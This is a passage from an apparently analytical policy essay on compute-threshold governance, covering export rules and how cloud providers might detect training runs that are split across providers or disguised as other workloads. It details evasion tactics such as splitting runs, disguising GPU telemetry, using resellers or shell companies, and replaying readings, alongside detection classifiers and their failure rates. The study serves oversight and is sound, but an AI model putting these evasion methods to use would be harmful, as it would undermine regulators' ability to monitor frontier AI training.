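10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 380 days

A customer at the threshold would therefore need a little over a year to reach the EU's figure and more than ten years to reach California's. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half.

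The threshold is strict by the standards of the largest runs. Each of the twelve jobs in the example uses about 2,900 H100s, almost four times the limit, so a Chinese developer's provider would need a licence for any one of them. But 760 chips are enough to train a good model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. On 760 such chips, this would take about five months.

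A practical advantage of counting speed is that an operator can work out the TPP of the machines it assigns to a customer without knowing what the customer does with them. The use does matter for one exception in the rule, which covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. If a customer claims this exemption, the operator has to find a way to check that the chips are being used for that purpose.

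It is unclear whose use the operator should add up. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity" from the listed countries, while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) uses the plural "companies". Two unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 400 H100s in the same building without a licence if the limit applies to each customer, but they would exceed it if it applies to all such customers together.

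### What "linked" covers

The rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks let them pool their machines, share work and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, and the firm's description includes no maximum distance or minimum link speed.

The November rule is a clear improvement on the 2023 order for commercial systems that join several sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that connects two data centres 83 kilometres apart by optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. The 2023 order would have treated them as two clusters because the machines are not in a single data centre. Under the November rule they look like a clear case of linked facilities, so 400 H100s at each site would count as 800 and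 exceed the limit.

It is much less clear how the rules apply when the customer connects the chips. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators and trains one model on all 2,800. Each operator is below the limit, but the combined chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over 100 days.

The phrase "as a unified whole" seems to describe how operators run their facilities, and these four operators run theirs separately. Morrison Foerster advises "multi-site operators" to check whether their own sites count together, which supports this reading. One could still argue that the data centres are linked, because they exchange data over digital links, share the work of one training run and each hold a copy of the same model. Whether the rule ever combines unrelated operators that serve the same customer is an open question for now. Morrison Foerster names the method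 of aggregation as one of the main subjects on which companies should send comments, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

Even if the Bureau decided that the four sites were linked, the rule would still depend on what each operator knew. US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. An operator that sees regular traffic to three other data centres might have to ask why. But an operator whose customer sends its updates through an ordinary storage service, as the Covenant-72B participants did, could honestly be unaware that the other three contracts exist.

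The rule could also encourage operators to divide up their own systems. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider using separate compute for customers from the listed countries. That would make it easier for an operator to show how much compute it supplies to those customers, but it would not reveal a run that continues at another company.

The rule applies only to customers from the listed countries, so it doesn't cover most developers. An American or European developer can rent any number of chips from any number of providers without triggering it.

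### Counting by buyer or by customer

A hardware rule can count by buyer instead of by building. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published one that did in January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world, with an exception for small purchases. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, the exception allowed a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, counting shipments from all exporters together.

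No individual exporter would have known that total, so the rule required the recipient to track it and tell the Bureau when it reached the limit, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice to the Bureau, which would have given the government its own records of these larger shipments to compare with what recipients reported.

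This rule came closer than any other US rule to a total across suppliers, but it would not have solved the problem of split runs. It counted the chips that a company received, so a developer who rented from three such companies would not have appeared in the figures. The government never enforced the rule, so it was never tested, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

Current export rules produce some records that the Bureau could combine. A rule published in January requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users that are located, or have parent companies, in China or seven other places (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, on condition that the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US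 curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). With these lists and reports, officials might notice that the same customer appears at several data centres. They would learn who has access to chips and where, but not which jobs belong to one run.

The November rule counts by data centre partly because the Bureau's legal powers cover the movement of goods, software and technology. Wiley finds that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud services without abolishing it. The licence requirement still applies to the transfer or new use of a chip. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill contains no compute threshold, but with that authority Commerce could in principle write a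 rule about the total compute that one customer rents from all providers. Such a rule would fit split runs better than one that counts by data centre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the lowest hardware threshold of any prominent proposal. Governments that joined the agreement would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about 250,000 TPP, or a fiftieth of the November threshold) and require it to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to do that much computation.

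The proposal's definition of a cluster is unusually wide. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to perform work together. The last condition covers slow links and separate owners, so in principle it would include all four data centres in the example above. But an inspector could apply it only after discovering that the chips were working together. The proposal's strength comes mostly from its low threshold, because nearly every cluster useful for training would already be on the register. The low threshold would also require a vast number of registrations, including those of many universities and small companies that fall far below the thresholds in existing law.

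### Who has the figures

In general, the laws on models define the right total and rely on the developer to report it, while hardware rules count only what is in one place or linked. The AI Diffusion Rule is an exception because it added up one buyer's chips across exporters, wherever the buyer put them. The November rule might become another if the Bureau interprets "linked" broadly.

None of the laws or hardware rules makes anyone responsible for collecting several providers' records and working out which entries belong to the same run. Only the developer has all the figures, and in a case of structuring it has a reason to keep them apart.

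| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold | Who reports or applies | Would parts of a run at unrelated providers count together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation for one model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Computation for one model, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations | Developer, with no duty to state the total | Yes, for a single developer |
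| Order 14110, models (revoked) | Computation for one model | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Yes |
| Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Speed of fast-linked machines at one site | 10²⁰ operations per second | Company that has the cluster | No |
| November 2026 rule | Speed of chips serving customers from listed countries | 12,000,000 TPP | Exporter, owner or operator | Unclear |
| AI Diffusion Rule exception (rescinded) | Chips delivered to one buyer in a year | 26,900,000 TPP | Buyer | No, if the developer rents |
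| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Speed of chips that share a site, fast links or work | 16 H100s | Governments | Yes, if inspectors discover the connection |

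## What a provider can learn from a single job

If only the developer has all the figures, an overseer needs someone else who can check them, and for rented chips the obvious candidate is the provider. Heim and colleagues used the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews from late 2023 and early 2024 to examine what a provider can find out without reading a customer's code or data.

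### What providers record

The available data falls into five levels:

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Order and bill | Number and type of chips, hours in use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines, traffic in and out | Yes | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
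| Chip | How busy the cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| Code and data | The program, its settings, the training data | No | Depends on the method of checking |

The order and the bill are the most reliable of these, because a customer can't use 3,000 chips without ordering them. They also allow a simple first test, since someone who orders tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them is probably planning a large training run. A provider can get most of what it needs to estimate the job's FLOP from the order and the bill, and can use readings from the chips to measure the level of use instead of assuming it.

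Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, to help detect runs that a developer carries out at several companies in sequence. At 40% of their top speed, 35,000 H100s take about eight days to do 10²⁵ FLOP and less than three months to do 10²⁶. An eight-day order for that many chips stays far below a threshold of 10²⁶, but from the rate a provider can see that the customer has access to a cluster that could cross it. The rate helps much less with jobs that run in parallel. At its own rate, each of the twelve jobs in the running example would need almost three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

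At the cluster level, traffic between machines shows which of them are working on the same task, even if the provider can't tell what the task is. Providers also measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to have little contact with outside networks while they ran. Providers can no longer safely assume this, because participants in runs such as Covenant-72B exchange updates over the internet throughout training. A provider that treats low outside traffic as a sign of training could therefore rate part of a coordinated run as less suspicious than an ordinary training job.

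Data from the chips is the most useful for working out what a job is doing, but it is difficult to collect from the "bare metal" machines that customers with very large training jobs sometimes rent. The provider may therefore lack this data for some of the jobs that matter most.

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they have permission, need to keep the system working or are under a legal order. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which runs a program in a protected part of a chip, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this method for checking training in commercial use.

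### Telling training from other work

A provider classifies a job by comparing its readings with those of known jobs. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy, while answering users' questions keeps them busier at some times than others. Training on a given amount of text also takes roughly three times as much energy as running the finished model on it, because training includes a backward pass. A customer can spread this energy use over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't avoid it entirely while training.

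No single reading is enough to tell whether a job is training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari looked at how many calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried on an H100, 101 fell within the normal range for training. They therefore built a classifier that also uses patterns over time.

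The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's own management software supplies:

- how busy the chip's cores are
- how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processor
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent to the rest of the computer
- data received from it

Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. But a detailed profiling tool that other researchers used to identify types of AI work increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no cloud company could accept.

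Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs. They count 162 different workloads among these, although their workload totals for each category add up to slightly fewer. In 867 of the runs they trained AI models, and in 421 of those they tried to disguise the training. Another 352 runs used already trained models, and the other 185 did something other than AI, such as scientific computing, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They used nine chip models, ranging from a laptop graphics chip to Nvidia's B200.

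The researchers cut the readings into overlapping windows, most of them 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then classified the windows with a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, in this case 400. They tested it only on runs it had not learned from.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of those from training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it without any data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, it was right more than 99% of the time, whichever model they left out.

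These are good results for such simple readings, but the experiments were small. The runs lasted less than three minutes on average, and each used at most eight chips in one machine. One of the twelve jobs in the example would fill about 360 such machines for 100 days. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. They tested only Nvidia chips and left out some common data-centre work, such as serving many users at once.

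Earlier classifiers had similar gaps. Heim and colleagues cite one that told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy, but they warn that researchers mostly produced the example jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Real customers' jobs are much more varied.

### When the customer disguises the job

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to make training look like other work, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise to learn from, it detected that disguise every time.

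A real monitor would also face disguises that nobody had shown it. To imitate this, Rahman and Tajdari left one family out, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing family. The paper gives an average of 95.2% for this test, but its abstract gives a range of 43–87% for the hardest cases. The two figures cover different families:

| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Families | Average detected | Lowest and highest family |
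|---|---|---|---|
| Made without access to the classifier's workings | 18 | 95.2% | 59–100% |
| Made with access to them | 2 | 65% | 43–87% |
| All | 20 | 92.2% | 43–100% |

The abstract's range comes only from the fifth round, when the evader could study how the previous classifier worked. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%, and three of those five did not depend on inside knowledge.

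The averages somewhat overstate how well the classifier would do against a developer with a lot at stake, who would look for the disguise that works best. The 59% and 43% therefore matter more than the 95%. But the weak results all came from training on a single chip. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of jobs in each of the four families that spread training over several chips, even when those families were missing from its training data. Large jobs resemble these families more closely, since their chips have to exchange data and each exchange gives the monitor more evidence.

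Disguising a training job also makes it more expensive. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested four disguises on one chip and found that they cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At $2 per chip-hour, one of the twelve jobs costs about $14 million. With the same loss of speed, it would cost between $19 million and $45 million.

Measurements from different levels can also expose a disguise that one level misses. Rahman and Tajdari compared the AI chip's readings on one desktop computer with the power the whole machine drew from the wall. Some disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work much harder. The AI chip's readings did not show this, but the power used by the rest of the machine rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200.

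### Whether the readings are genuine

All of this assumes that the readings are real. The provider can usually trust them if it controls the machine and the customer controls only its own software. But a company that runs its own data centre could give an outside inspector invented readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold for such a company only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings.

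An inspector could instead measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip worked. Their main data set has 930 recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, the use of finished models and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the software updated the model's weights, which mostly involves moving data in memory.

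The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. Under the fourth, it detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule that looks specifically for the dip. The practical drawback is that the inspector needs physical access to the machines and probably a permanent presence in the building.

Both classifiers learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like, again with a probe on one H200. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records examples of that work, and the monitor flags anything that looks different, so the inspector doesn't have to predict how someone might disguise training. In a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 short periods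 of training hidden in permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This method would be hard to use in a public cloud. An alarm means only that the work was not on the list, and Kimpson found that undeclared non-AI work set it off almost continuously. The inspector would therefore need recordings of everything each customer might legitimately do. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor stop detecting training without any sign, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known examples. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very few for one chip, but at that rate 2,900 chips with a probe each would produce about 330 an hour. The experiment used only one model, a very small one with 168 million parameters.

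In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for evidence that would remain reliable even if neither the chip nor its host computer were trustworthy. They use timing and memory measurements that don't depend on the manufacturer's counters. These give statistical signs that a chip is in use. An overseer needs to know more than that about a job, but could use these signs to detect that a supposedly idle chip is working.

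### False alarms

Most jobs in a large cloud are not large training runs, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs that are not training and classifies each one once. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it gets about 306 false alarms. If another 100 jobs are training, the classifier will find about 99 of them. The provider has about 405 alarms to look into, and about three-quarters of them are false.

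This calculation treats each job as a single 30-second window, because Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.06% on windows. A day-long job has 2,880 windows, and at that rate about 88 would look like training. A provider would have to combine the results, for example by flagging a job only if most of its windows look like training. If the errors are scattered at random, this rule would remove nearly all the false alarms. But if most errors come from a few types of work that closely resemble training, the provider would wrongly flag the same customers repeatedly.

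Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences for a customer wrongly reported to a regulator. They suggested that the provider first pick out the few customers with enough hardware for a very large run, check their identities and ask what they plan to do. The provider would then check the answers with the classifier and follow up on doubtful cases.

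A provider can greatly reduce false alarms by checking only large orders. If just 50 of the 10,000 non-training jobs use more than 1,000 chips, the expected number of false alarms falls to one or two. But splitting a run is most effective against this kind of check, because the provider has to lower the size threshold to catch the smaller pieces and then has many more innocent jobs to classify. False alarms increase even though the classifier is no less accurate.

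Someone also has to decide how sure the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less of it. A provider would probably prefer fewer alarms because it wants to keep its customers. If providers choose this threshold, they will probably miss more training than the published results suggest.

### Twelve jobs and twelve correct answers

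If the classifier were never wrong and nobody could tamper with the readings, it would label all twelve jobs in the running example as training, but each of them is allowed.

A developer who splits a training run across several jobs wouldn't need to disguise them as other kinds of work. Even a perfect classifier of single jobs would not show which training jobs belong to the same run. It would, however, make connected jobs much easier to search for, because it would rule out the thousands of jobs that are doing something else.

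A single job can contain hints that it is part of a coordinated run. A provider might notice that a training job sends out data at regular intervals and receives much more in return. The job might be exchanging updates with other jobs, but it might also be saving backups or fetching training data, and encryption would hide the difference. If the developer runs the jobs in sequence, the provider might see a job begin by loading a large file of weights, but any job that fine-tunes a published model or resumes after a breakdown also begins this way.

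The provider could also ask whether the job is part of a larger run, by adding the question to the declarations that Heim and colleagues propose. Honest developers with split runs would say yes, including those who split a run only because no single site had enough electricity. A developer who wanted to hide the larger run would have to lie in writing, which might make the lie easier to punish later, but the provider could not check the answer from that job alone.

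The same hints are much stronger evidence when they match activity in another job. If two jobs send out updates of the same size at the same times for weeks, or one job loads a file that another has just saved, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone has to compare the records of different jobs to notice this.

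## Why shared clouds do not look across customers' jobs

When two connected jobs run at the same provider, the provider has records of both and would only need to compare them. But as of early December 2026, no provider seems to have publicly described a system that compares different customers' jobs to check whether they are training one model. Some may do this privately. Heim and colleagues point out that no major provider even publishes exactly how it measures customers' use for billing, so the lack of a public description is weak evidence that no such system exists.

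However, providers have published similar work, in which they analyse thousands of jobs together to find broken equipment and make better use of their machines. This makes some of the usual explanations for why they don't look for coordinated runs across customers' jobs less convincing.

### The closest existing systems

Alibaba Cloud runs a training service with over 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 training tasks at a time. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors its network. Customers' software runs in containers, which are isolated packages of code and data that can share a physical machine. Alibaba can't see how customers designed their models, but it needs to know which containers exchange data because one broken connection can stop a whole training task.

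In ordinary training, the chips synchronise in every round, which typically takes about 30 seconds, so their network cards send data in regular bursts. SkeletonHunter uses these bursts to infer which paths the training traffic takes, then tests those paths for faults. Between March and August 2024, it found 4,816 network failures. About 98% of its alarms were correct, and it missed less than 1% of failures. Only two central servers collect and process the data from all 40,000 network connections.

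Alibaba's experience shows that a provider can find out which machines are working together without reading anyone's code and using little computing power. But SkeletonHunter maps the traffic inside one task, where the provider already knows which containers belong together because one customer requested them. It also relies on frequent bursts over a fast internal network. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates over the internet about every 20 minutes, roughly 40 times less often than those bursts. Nobody has publicly shown that a similar method could connect two customers' jobs from such infrequent internet traffic.

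Microsoft has compared the processor use of virtual machines that the same subscription, a type of account, ran in different regions of its Azure cloud. *How Different are the Cloud Workloads?*, a 2023 study by Qin, Ma and colleagues, used a week of data on millions of virtual machines belonging to tens of thousands of subscriptions. The data gave each machine's average processor use for every five minutes.

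One of Microsoft's own services peaked at the same moments in regions with different time zones. The researchers inferred that it sent users' requests to whichever region had room, and the team that ran it confirmed this. Microsoft then moved some of the work from one Canadian region to another, which reduced the share of underused processor cores in the first from 23% to 16%.

Comparing subscriptions with each other in the same way would be a simple form of cross-job monitoring. The study did not do this, and it covered general computing rather than AI training. It also describes outside customers' work as "more opaque" than Microsoft's own. Still, Qin and colleagues want a central database that continuously learns about jobs from routine measurements, and a cross-job monitor would need something similar.

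### Isolation and closed machines

Keeping customers apart is a large part of what shared cloud providers sell. Few companies would put an unreleased model on equipment they share with a competitor if the competitor might be able to read the model. At Alibaba, each customer's containers communicate over a virtual network that runs on top of the physical one. Software on each machine and its network cards keeps different customers' traffic separate, even when it travels over the same cables.

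Network isolation hides customers from each other but not from the provider, which has to know whose traffic is whose to keep it separate. Isolation may make a coordinated run between accounts easier to notice. When two jobs in separate virtual networks exchange updates, the data has to leave one network and enter the other, and the provider can record both events.

The provider also doesn't look at the customer's code and data on a rented machine, but it still has the order, the power readings and the traffic volumes.

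Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*, see the closed box mainly as a waste of money. Providers can't plan well for jobs they know little about. Customers know little about the network because providers keep the details private, both for competitive reasons and to stay free to change their equipment. The paper proposes HarmonAIze, an interface that would let the two sides share more. For instance, a customer could let the provider manage the exchanges between chips, or tell it how often to save checkpoints. Canini and colleagues cite an earlier system in which network-aware exchanges performed 2.4 times better.

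A provider that managed exchanges and checkpoints would have much better evidence of what passes between jobs, but only for customers who accepted the service. A developer with a run to hide could refuse it. Still, the proposal, which has two co-authors at Microsoft, suggests that keeping jobs closed to the provider is a commercial arrangement and that both providers and customers have reasons to change it.

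### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption prevents the provider from reading what a job sends, so if two jobs exchange model updates, the provider can't tell from the contents that the updates belong to the same model. It can still see the size, timing and direction of the traffic, and the address at the other end.

These facts can reveal which AI model someone is using and what they are using it for. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten language models. Their software identified the model from traffic patterns alone with 97.7% accuracy, averaged so that each model counted equally. It also identified which of six categories a user's question belonged to 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. In another test, on groups of AI agents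 working together, it identified the type of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

The experiments covered chatbots and agents, so the percentages don't apply to training, but they do show that software can recognise patterns in encrypted data. Training may be easier to recognise because a coordinated run can repeat the same exchange thousands of times. However, the developer controls the software at both ends and could make this harder by changing when and how it sends data.

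The address at the other end of a connection is a less reliable clue. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could use traffic to outside addresses to judge whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. This works best when the jobs connect directly. If they exchange data through a storage company, as in Covenant-72B, the provider has to rely on the size and timing of the traffic.

### Confidential computing

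Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it. The provider's software on the machine could then, in principle, read the customer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a protected area that the provider's software can't read. The hardware can also produce evidence of which code is running there. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that more and more providers were offering it.

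Confidential computing prevents providers from searching the memory of two jobs for the same weights. This makes little difference in practice, since providers generally promise not to look there anyway. They can still see the customer's order, the power draw of the whole machine, and the volume of traffic in and out.

The same technology could help a monitor if customers were required to prove certain facts with it, since a developer who wanted to hide a run would not volunteer the proofs. Each job could be required to produce a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for the weights it started with and the weights it saved. The monitor could then connect a series of jobs by matching the fingerprints, without seeing any of the models. Such proofs are some way off. Heim and colleagues mention early research on proving facts about training, such as how much compute a job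 used, but describe it as less advanced than work on auditing finished models.

### Bare machines and short-lived records

When a customer rents whole "bare metal" machines, the provider may lose the readings from the chips, but it keeps those from the network. Renting this way therefore hides what a job is doing more than it hides which other jobs it communicates with.

Alibaba's system monitors containers, which limits what one can conclude from it. Liu and colleagues explain that containers suit ordinary customers, while professional customers can make full use of physical clusters. The developers with the largest runs are more likely to be professional customers.

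Another obstacle is that providers collect measurements mainly to bill customers and keep equipment working. An engineer looking for a faulty switch needs recent readings from one part of one network and has little use for last year's readings from every region. Heim and colleagues report that how long providers keep a record depends on its sensitivity and its business or legal purpose. Providers have to keep bills for their accounts, but may not have to keep detailed traffic logs as long.

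For jobs that run one after another, this can destroy the only evidence, which is the record of what each job saved and loaded. Jobs that run in parallel are easier to detect, because even rough measurements may be enough. In Covenant-72B, the chips trained for 20 minutes and then waited about 70 seconds for an exchange. If a provider kept only five-minute averages, like those in the Azure study, recorded chip activity would still dip by up to 23% in roughly one reading out of four. Two jobs that dipped together for weeks would stand out. A year of these averages would take far less space than a year of detailed logs.

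### Who the customer is

Even a provider that wanted to add up each customer's use would have to decide which accounts belong to the same customer. On Azure, any user can create several subscriptions. A company might do so to give each department its own budget or to separate experiments from a working product, so having many accounts is not suspicious. Using several providers is not suspicious either. Qin and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which 89% of cloud customers had a strategy of using more than one.

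Resellers make it harder to look across customers' jobs. A reseller rents machines from a provider and rents them out again, so the provider's records show the reseller's name and not the user's. Ten users of one reseller may look like one customer, and one developer who rents through four resellers may look like four. Online marketplaces that match users with owners of spare chips can divide the information further, because the marketplace may know who the user is without seeing the network traffic, while the owner may see the traffic without knowing the user.

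Resellers hide the customer's identity from the cloud provider, but if the machines are in the provider's own building, the provider can still measure their power use and network traffic. It could notice that two resellers' machines exchange data at the same times, but it would then have to ask the resellers who the users are.

Providers could make this a condition of the contract, and governments have started to push them to do so. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers, which never took effect, would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers too. The export rule of November 2026, as Morrison Foerster describe it, covers significant computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" companies from the listed countries. The word "for" suggests that an operator can't ignore the final user just because a reseller signed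 the contract.

### What providers already do about fraud

Providers do connect accounts when they have a reason to. Besides names and payment details, they typically collect phone numbers, identity documents, tax numbers and identifiers for login devices. According to Heim and colleagues, providers use their records to detect fraud and abuse, and share some of them with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. If two accounts use the same card or log in from the same laptop, a provider has good reason to think they belong together. Heim and colleagues do not explain which details providers compare, or how many must match before a provider links two accounts.

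This weakens the argument that comparing customers goes against the nature of a cloud, since providers already do it and even share information with other companies. But fraud checks look for accounts with the same owner, and a shared owner doesn't show that the accounts' jobs belong to the same run. The checks also work best against people who reuse their details. A developer that could afford tens of thousands of chips could also afford to set up separate companies with separate bank accounts. To find the owner behind them, a provider might need the methods banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports.

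Providers also have reason to look for hidden cryptocurrency mining, in which someone takes over an account, or opens one with a stolen card, and mines while another person or the provider pays. This is easier to find than a coordinated run because the mining breaks the rules on every machine where it happens, so a provider can catch it by checking machines one at a time.

A single company also has better network evidence than these difficulties might suggest. Heim and colleagues consider it "relatively straightforward" to detect a run that a developer spreads over several of one provider's data centres, because the provider can see all the relevant infrastructure and customer records, but they did not test this. Their judgement is most convincing when the developer uses one account, since the provider then knows whose jobs to compare. If the developer uses several accounts or resellers,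 the provider has to find the developer's jobs among those of its other customers.

### Why providers have little reason to look

Providers lose money to fraud and stolen computing time, but they earn money from a coordinated run because the developer pays for every chip. At $2 per chip-hour, the four jobs that each provider hosts in the twelve-job example would bring in about $56 million. A provider that wrongly accused such a customer of hiding a training run could lose one of its largest contracts, and it would currently lose nothing by failing to notice a real one.

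Customers may also prefer a provider that monitors them less, because they worry about leaks of commercial secrets or about what a government could demand to see. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign developer could reasonably fear that records collected to check compute thresholds would be used for another purpose. If only one provider or one country monitored more closely, some customers might move elsewhere, and the overseer would no longer be able to monitor them at all.

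A provider may have an even stronger reason not to look when it has a stake in the developer. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues cite the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. In such cases the provider and developer both benefit from fast progress, so Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection instead of relying on the provider.

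No existing rule changes these incentives for coordinated runs in general. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions, so operators have to check who their customers are but not whether the customers' jobs are connected.

The chip industry is also concentrating on smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This should make smuggling harder, but Nvidia announced no comparison of the jobs that the chips run.

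### Limits and choices

Only some of these obstacles come from the technology:

| Obstacle | Limit or choice? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic and protected memory | Limit on reading contents | Customers prove specific facts about their jobs |
| Traffic to another company | Limit on what one provider can see | Providers combine their records |
| False or hidden owners | Partly a limit | Providers investigate the few customers with very large orders |
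| Closed and bare machines | Mostly a choice | Contracts require customers to disclose more |
| Short-lived records | Choice | Providers keep rough averages for longer |
| Resellers | Choice | Contracts require resellers to identify users |
| Lack of incentive | Choice | The same duty applies to all competing providers |

The table omits isolation because isolation doesn't stop a provider from comparing jobs. Privacy law and existing contracts partly determine some of the choices by restricting what the provider may do with its records.

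A monitor can look for matching traffic instead of reading contents, and providers can already measure traffic on their own networks. The limit on reading contents therefore matters less than how reliably providers could tell a coordinated run from the ordinary traffic of unrelated customers.

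## Finding linked jobs inside one provider

At the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Seferis and Fist presented the most detailed published method for telling a coordinated run from unrelated jobs. They designed it for a group of providers that share records, but a single provider could run it on its own customers.

### Five assumptions

The method depends on these assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model.
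2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, link speeds and outside traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know which customer runs each job.
4. Providers may report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using code numbers instead of names.
5. Developers want a new model within a reasonable time. This is typically about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume 18 months at most.

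The first and fourth matter only when several providers work together. The fifth matters most inside a single provider, because it allows monitoring to consider how fast a customer computes as well as how much. If monitoring forces a developer to take three years or more to train a model, Seferis and Fist count that as a success, because other companies' models will be far ahead by then.

### Two algorithms

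The first algorithm classifies each job separately. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, it checks whether the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines reach their thresholds. It labels the job "training" if all three do, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do. The analysis does not consider non-training jobs further.

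This method is much cruder than a classifier that learns what training looks like. Seferis and Fist chose it because they would rather keep a doubtful job than miss one that is part of training. They argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs.

That partly answers the warning about disguised training in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, because a disguised job still needs as many chips and so stays on the list. But large jobs that aren't training stay on the list too. A provider that wants a shorter list needs a good classifier, and then a disguise that fools the classifier would defeat the method.

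The second algorithm takes one customer and that customer's remaining jobs. For every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, it adds up:

- jobs that ran one after another
- jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data
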